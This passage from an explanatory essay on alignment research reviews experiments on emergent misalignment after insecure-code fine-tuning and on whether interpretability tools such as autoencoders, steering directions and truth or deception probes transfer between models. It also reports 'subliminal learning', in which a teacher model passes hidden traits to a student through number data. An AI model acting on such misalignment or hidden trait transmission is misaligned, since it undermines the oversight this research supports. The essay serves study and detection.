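Experiments on people suggested that similar settings, varied examples and abstract teaching help learners apply their knowledge to new problems. For AI values, similarity has the best support of the three, since training on insecure code affected a model's answers in code format far more than its ordinary answers. The similarity can be irrelevant, as it was for the students who noticed only that two stories had a hero. Dubiński and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that presents the bad conduct as acceptable. This prevented misconduct on standard questions, but instructions similar to the one used in training could bring the misconduct back, even if their meaning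 was the opposite. Training on a model's own answers, or on examples with written reasoning, reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

More varied training also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools to safety training that consisted of simple conversations. The requests stayed the same and the tools were useless for them, but misconduct in the agentic tests fell faster. This supports the prediction that varied examples promote transfer, though the researchers changed the instructions and tools together, so either could have been responsible.

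The evidence on abstract teaching resembles Gick and Holyoak's results more than Bassok and Holyoak's. Gick and Holyoak found that adding a principle to a single story helped little, and Li and colleagues similarly found that explanations or examples alone had much less effect than both together. Bassok and Holyoak's algebra students learned formulas that applied to any content, whereas an example of honest conduct always involves honesty about something in particular.

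Bransford and Schwartz argued that tests of transfer should measure how fast people learn in the new setting, and their objection also applies here. After reading the documents, the two Qwen models needed 10 to 60 times fewer example conversations to reach a given level of conduct. Testing the models after they had read only the documents would have missed most of this benefit.

No experiment here tests the advice to have learners compare examples, such as a lie in a conversation and a false report in a long task. A test should use a third setting where the model has something to gain by lying.

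## Whether interpretability findings carry from one model to another

Testers can try only the settings they think of, so researchers also look inside models for signs of dishonesty and other faults. They do much of this work on small open models, whose weights anyone can download, because outsiders can't record the internal activity of closed ones. If models converge, findings from a small open model should also apply to a large closed one. Otherwise, researchers have to study every new model from scratch.

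Whether an interpretability result carries over depends on whether we mean the finding, the tool or the explanation. Suppose researchers find that a small model has a direction for refusing harmful requests. The finding carries over if a large model also has such a direction. The tool carries over if the small model's direction, translated into the large model's coordinates, makes the large model refuse. The explanation carries over if both models arrive at a refusal by the same steps. A large model could have its own refusal direction but use different steps to determine which requests to refuse.

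### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that finds candidates without labels. It turns a model's activity h at one layer into a longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activity from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

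In the common TopK version, σ keeps only the k largest entries of z. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages where it is active.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and their activity is (3, 4). Two features, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), can rebuild it with strengths 3 and 4. A single feature along (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it with strength 5. If the model often produces activity in that direction, an autoencoder that can use only one feature at a time will tend to learn the single feature.

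### One model, different random seeds

Before comparing the features of two models, we need to know how well two autoencoders agree when they are trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of each pair one to one and counted a feature as shared if the cosine between the two matched directions was at least 0.7. On the small model Pythia-160M, autoencoders with roughly 33,000 features shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared 30%.

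As more autoencoders were trained, the share of features found in only one of them fell slowly. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single autoencoder therefore misses features that a researcher would want to know about.

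Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. These autoencoders had half as many features as the ones trained on Pythia, which probably explains some of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose found that smaller autoencoders agree more.

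Removing the unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things such as fragments of words. But as a group they covered nearly the same part of the space in every run, so they weren't just noise.

Two autoencoders can represent the same plane with different features. One might use directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the other directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can rebuild any vector in the plane from two features, but their closest directions are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so the two autoencoders would have no shared features. Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in one plane. Those 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time, while the others reappeared almost always.

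If autoencoders for two models share 40% of their features, the models may be very different or practically the same. To find out which, a researcher has to compare that figure with the share for two autoencoders trained on the same model. A convincing description of a feature doesn't answer that question either. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automatically written descriptions of them could still score well.

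### Features that two models share

A crosscoder learns a single list of features for two models, so researchers don't have to match separate lists. They run the same text through models A and B. One encoder takes A's activity as input and another takes B's, and the crosscoder averages their outputs and keeps the largest entries. A separate decoder for each model then rebuilds that model's activity from these shared entries.

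Each feature therefore has one strength but two directions, one in each model. The researcher classes a feature as shared if both directions are about equally long, and as exclusive to A if its direction in B has almost no length, because it then contributes almost nothing to B's activity.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. It counted 18,940 shared features. Another 910 were exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, and the ordinary model had more exclusive features than that. But *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that crosscoders favour shared features, because a feature that helps to rebuild both models reduces the training error more. The high count of shared features is therefore weak evidence of convergence. Equal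 lengths also don't show that two models use a feature in the same way.

Some kinds of feature carry over better than others. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, translated features from a smaller GPT-2 model to a larger one. They sorted the features by having another model rewrite sentences with the same structure but new content, so a sentence about buying fruit might become one about fostering pets. They called a feature structural if it was active in every version, as a feature for the last comma in a list would be, and semantic otherwise.

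Structural features carried over fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to carry over either very well or very badly. A deception feature would presumably be semantic, so we can't assume it has a good counterpart even in a larger model of the same family.

### Moving a direction

To move a direction from model A to model B, a researcher gives both models the same prompts, records their activity, and fits a linear map:

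h_B ≈ W h_A + b

Let v be A's average activity on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. The constant b cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, so the direction to use in B is Wv. The researcher adds Wv to B's activity while B answers harmless requests, and counts how often B refuses.

Two comparisons are needed. One is with B's own (native) direction, calculated from B's activity on the same kinds of request. The other is with a random direction of the same length, since a strong enough push in any direction can change what a model does. The result is usually a share of the native effect:

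recovery = (effect of carried direction − no intervention) / (effect of native direction − no intervention)

If B normally refuses 2% of harmless requests, 92% with its own direction and 47% with the carried one, recovery is 45/90, or 50%.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, using 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Besides refusal, they moved a direction that scores possible answers to a question by how likely they are to be correct. The table shows average recovery for maps fitted on different prompts. Negative figures mean that the direction picked correct answers less often than the model did without it.

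| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Science questions | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus prompts like the tool's from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| The same, plus prompts of the tool's own kind | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| No map: random direction in B | 1% | −150% | −6% |

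For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests was enough to reach 102%. Model size hardly mattered once the map had such prompts. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model worked as well in a 70-billion-parameter model as the larger model's own direction.

### Why the prompts matter

The method for fitting the map, ridge regression, penalises large entries in W. This shrinks the map along any dimension in which the prompts hardly vary. In the simplest case, where the dimensions vary independently, the map keeps a share

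s / (s + λ)

of each dimension, where λ is the strength of the penalty and s is the sum of the prompts' squared deviations from their average in that dimension.

Suppose A and B have identical coordinates, λ is 9, and the refusal direction is (1, 1). The first dimension tracks the topic, which varies a lot among ordinary questions, so its s is 891. The second tracks harmfulness, which varies little among them, so its s is 1. The map keeps 99% of the direction's first component and 10% of its second, so the carried direction is (0.99, 0.10), which is 39 degrees from the original. If adding harmful requests raises the second s to 81, the carried direction becomes (0.99, 0.90), which is less than 3 degrees from the original.

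Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score, the share of the direction's length that remains after the shrinking. The score is 0.70 for the first map in the example and 0.95 for the second. In their refusal experiments, directions that scored at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the native effect on average, and those that scored below 0.8 recovered 4%. A map between two models can thus be tied to a particular setting, like a child's arithmetic.

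The 102% is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. If the prompts include both harmful and harmless requests, the regression can learn to map A's harmful group onto B's, which requires only that both models separate the two groups. A map fitted on ordinary questions doesn't have this advantage, so I think its 54% is better evidence that the models share some structure.

The practical benefit also depends on the tool. Calculating B's refusal direction from the same 32 requests recovered 97%, so moving A's direction saved no work. For the science questions, the direction moved from A was about as useful as 25 labelled questions in B.

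### Mixed results between model families

Steering has transferred less well in other experiments. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model on neutral text, then used them to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes, while transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own directions. Steering lost more in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of this difference arises because the target models' own probes were nearly perfect, which compresses their scores. On a scale that corrects for this, probes still transferred better in nine of the 12 comparisons.

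Even within one model, the direction that best detects a concept may be poor for steering the model. A good probe gives little weight to dimensions in which examples of the same class vary widely, whereas the difference between the class averages ignores this variation. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker's best probes had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of that difference. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes trained without a penalty on large weights pointed almost at right angles to directions trained to change a model's behaviour. With a suitable penalty, the angle fell to under 30 degrees. A probe's success on another model is therefore not evidence that steering will also carry over.

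Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tried a rotation, a stricter kind of map because it can't stretch the space. For each word, they calculated the direction that most raises a model's tendency to produce it. They fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also favour "puppy" over "carburetor", so they compared the side effects of directions mapped from another model with those of the model's own directions. The correlation averaged 0.78 in the middle layers, 92% of what the best linear map achieved.

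Directions also carried over between language models and image classifiers that had never learned from text, but with only 20% to 23% of the native effect. This partial transfer may occur because both kinds of model were trained on data about the same world, but it could also come from the classifiers' labels, which people chose.

The clearest failure to transfer between models concerns emergent misalignment. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code. The models then often put code into answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction removed the code from between 21 and 51 of 115 answers, while random directions had almost no effect in three of the four models. In six of 12 model pairs, directions taken from the other model removed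 the code from between 13 and 46 answers, but random or perpendicular directions of the same length did about as well.

Without those controls, the six pairs would have looked like successes. The carried directions may have been longer than the native ones, and so strong enough to disrupt the models whichever way they pointed. Syed also used only 115 prompts, so the maps may have been poor. The result gives no reason to think that the models represent misalignment alike, but it doesn't prove that they represent it differently.

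Some tests show little about whether steering directions carry over between models, because even a model's own directions have little effect in them. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal of 20 model pairs, in which directions carried over from another model succeeded 71.0% of the time, the model's own directions 68.0%, and the baseline 65.7%. Steering had a clearer effect in *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), where carried-over directions trailed the model's own by 5.6 points with the best map between models.

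Averages can also hide cases where transfer almost completely fails. Chen and colleagues took directions that make one Gemma model answer in a particular European language and applied them to another Gemma model. The transferred directions worked about as well as the second model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others.

### Truth probes and new kinds of text

A probe can fail on new text even in the model it was trained on. For example, a probe trained on plain statements about where cities are might detect whether a statement is true, or only whether the model associates the city with the country.

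| Statement | True | City and country associated |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

The two readings agree on the first two statements and disagree on the last two. In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained to separate true statements from false often failed on negated statements. The game-playing agent that ran past the coin had the same problem. Training on both plain and negated statements rules out the association. Yuchi and colleagues' number probes similarly did better after training on both notations.

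High accuracy on held-out questions doesn't rule out such failures. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance, but the training and test questions came from the same dataset. The effect of Armstrong and colleagues' method can depend heavily on the kind of question. In the smallest Llama model, a native direction raised accuracy on questions about common misconceptions from 30% to 73%, but on science questions it went from 37% to 34%.

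Detecting deception is harder still. A model can produce a false statement by mistake or as part of a story, so a probe that perfectly distinguishes true statements from false ones would not necessarily detect lies. Training a probe for lies requires examples in which the model produces a false statement despite having the correct information.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tested grammar probes trained on one language on others, across 17 languages, and found that accuracy fell as the languages' syntax differed more (a correlation of −0.66). But probes trained and tested on the same language were also less accurate for the more distant languages, and in four languages they were no better than chance. So some of the decline comes from weak probes rather than from differences in how the model represents the languages.

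Moving a probe to another model doesn't remove this weakness. If the probe detects association in model A, a good map between the models will make it detect association in model B too. Researchers therefore have to test a transferred probe on new kinds of text as well as in the new model.

### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described how one model can pass a trait to another through data in which people can't see it. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed outputs that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student was more likely to choose cats. They called this subliminal learning. It generally worked only when the two models had the same starting weights.

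This is evidence against a strong form of convergence. If every model linked numbers to other concepts in the same way, a student with different starting weights should pick up the preference too. Two models can both place 35 below 40 and still differ in these incidental links.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition to them:

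W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how complex the update added to the weights can be, and α sets its size. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles transferred best at rank 64. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

Whether a student showed its teacher's preference also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student was trained with a rank-32 LoRA on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, under a system prompt that called the student Qwen. It mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals under the same prompt, but in only 13% with no system prompt. The figure before fine-tuning was 9%. Switching off the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for the preferences tested this way.

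So the preference depended on the setting even within one model. But Nief and colleagues' title may be too broad, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them.

### What to presume and what to check

A finding is most likely to carry over between different fine-tuned versions of the same model, because they start from the same weights. Syed cites work in which researchers used a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned Qwen model to suppress misconduct in others as well. But the system prompt influences subliminal learning, so developers still have to test each version under the instructions it will receive.

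We can also reasonably presume that a capable language model from another family distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or praise from criticism. Researchers still need to check where and how strongly to intervene in each model. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, the refusal direction of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had no effect halfway through the network but worked three quarters of the way through. In Mistral-7B, which rarely refused anything, the model's own refusal direction was too weak to use as a reference.

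Researchers should not assume that a particular autoencoder feature will reappear in another model, since it may not reappear even in the same model. They also should not assume that a probe or steering direction taken from one model works in another until they have compared it with one derived from the second model and, for steering, with random directions.

Explanations need the most checking, because two models may follow different procedures even if a tool works perfectly in both. Usama and Chang's transferred probe read information that the models hardly seemed to use, and networks that add in similar ways can have quite different geometries. Chen and colleagues translated a feature that makes part of GPT-2 small ignore most of the text. In the larger GPT-2, it had the same effect on one part of the network but the opposite effect elsewhere. A researcher would have to repeat the causal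 interventions for each step in the second model to establish that the explanation carries over.

Outsiders can do none of this with closed models, because fitting a map requires recording the model's activity. They can still use an open model to decide what to test. If a probe on the open model tracks association instead of truth, they can ask the closed model about negated statements and see whether it makes the corresponding mistakes. Its answers would show whether it has the same weakness, but not whether the cause is the same. Only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can look for the cause.
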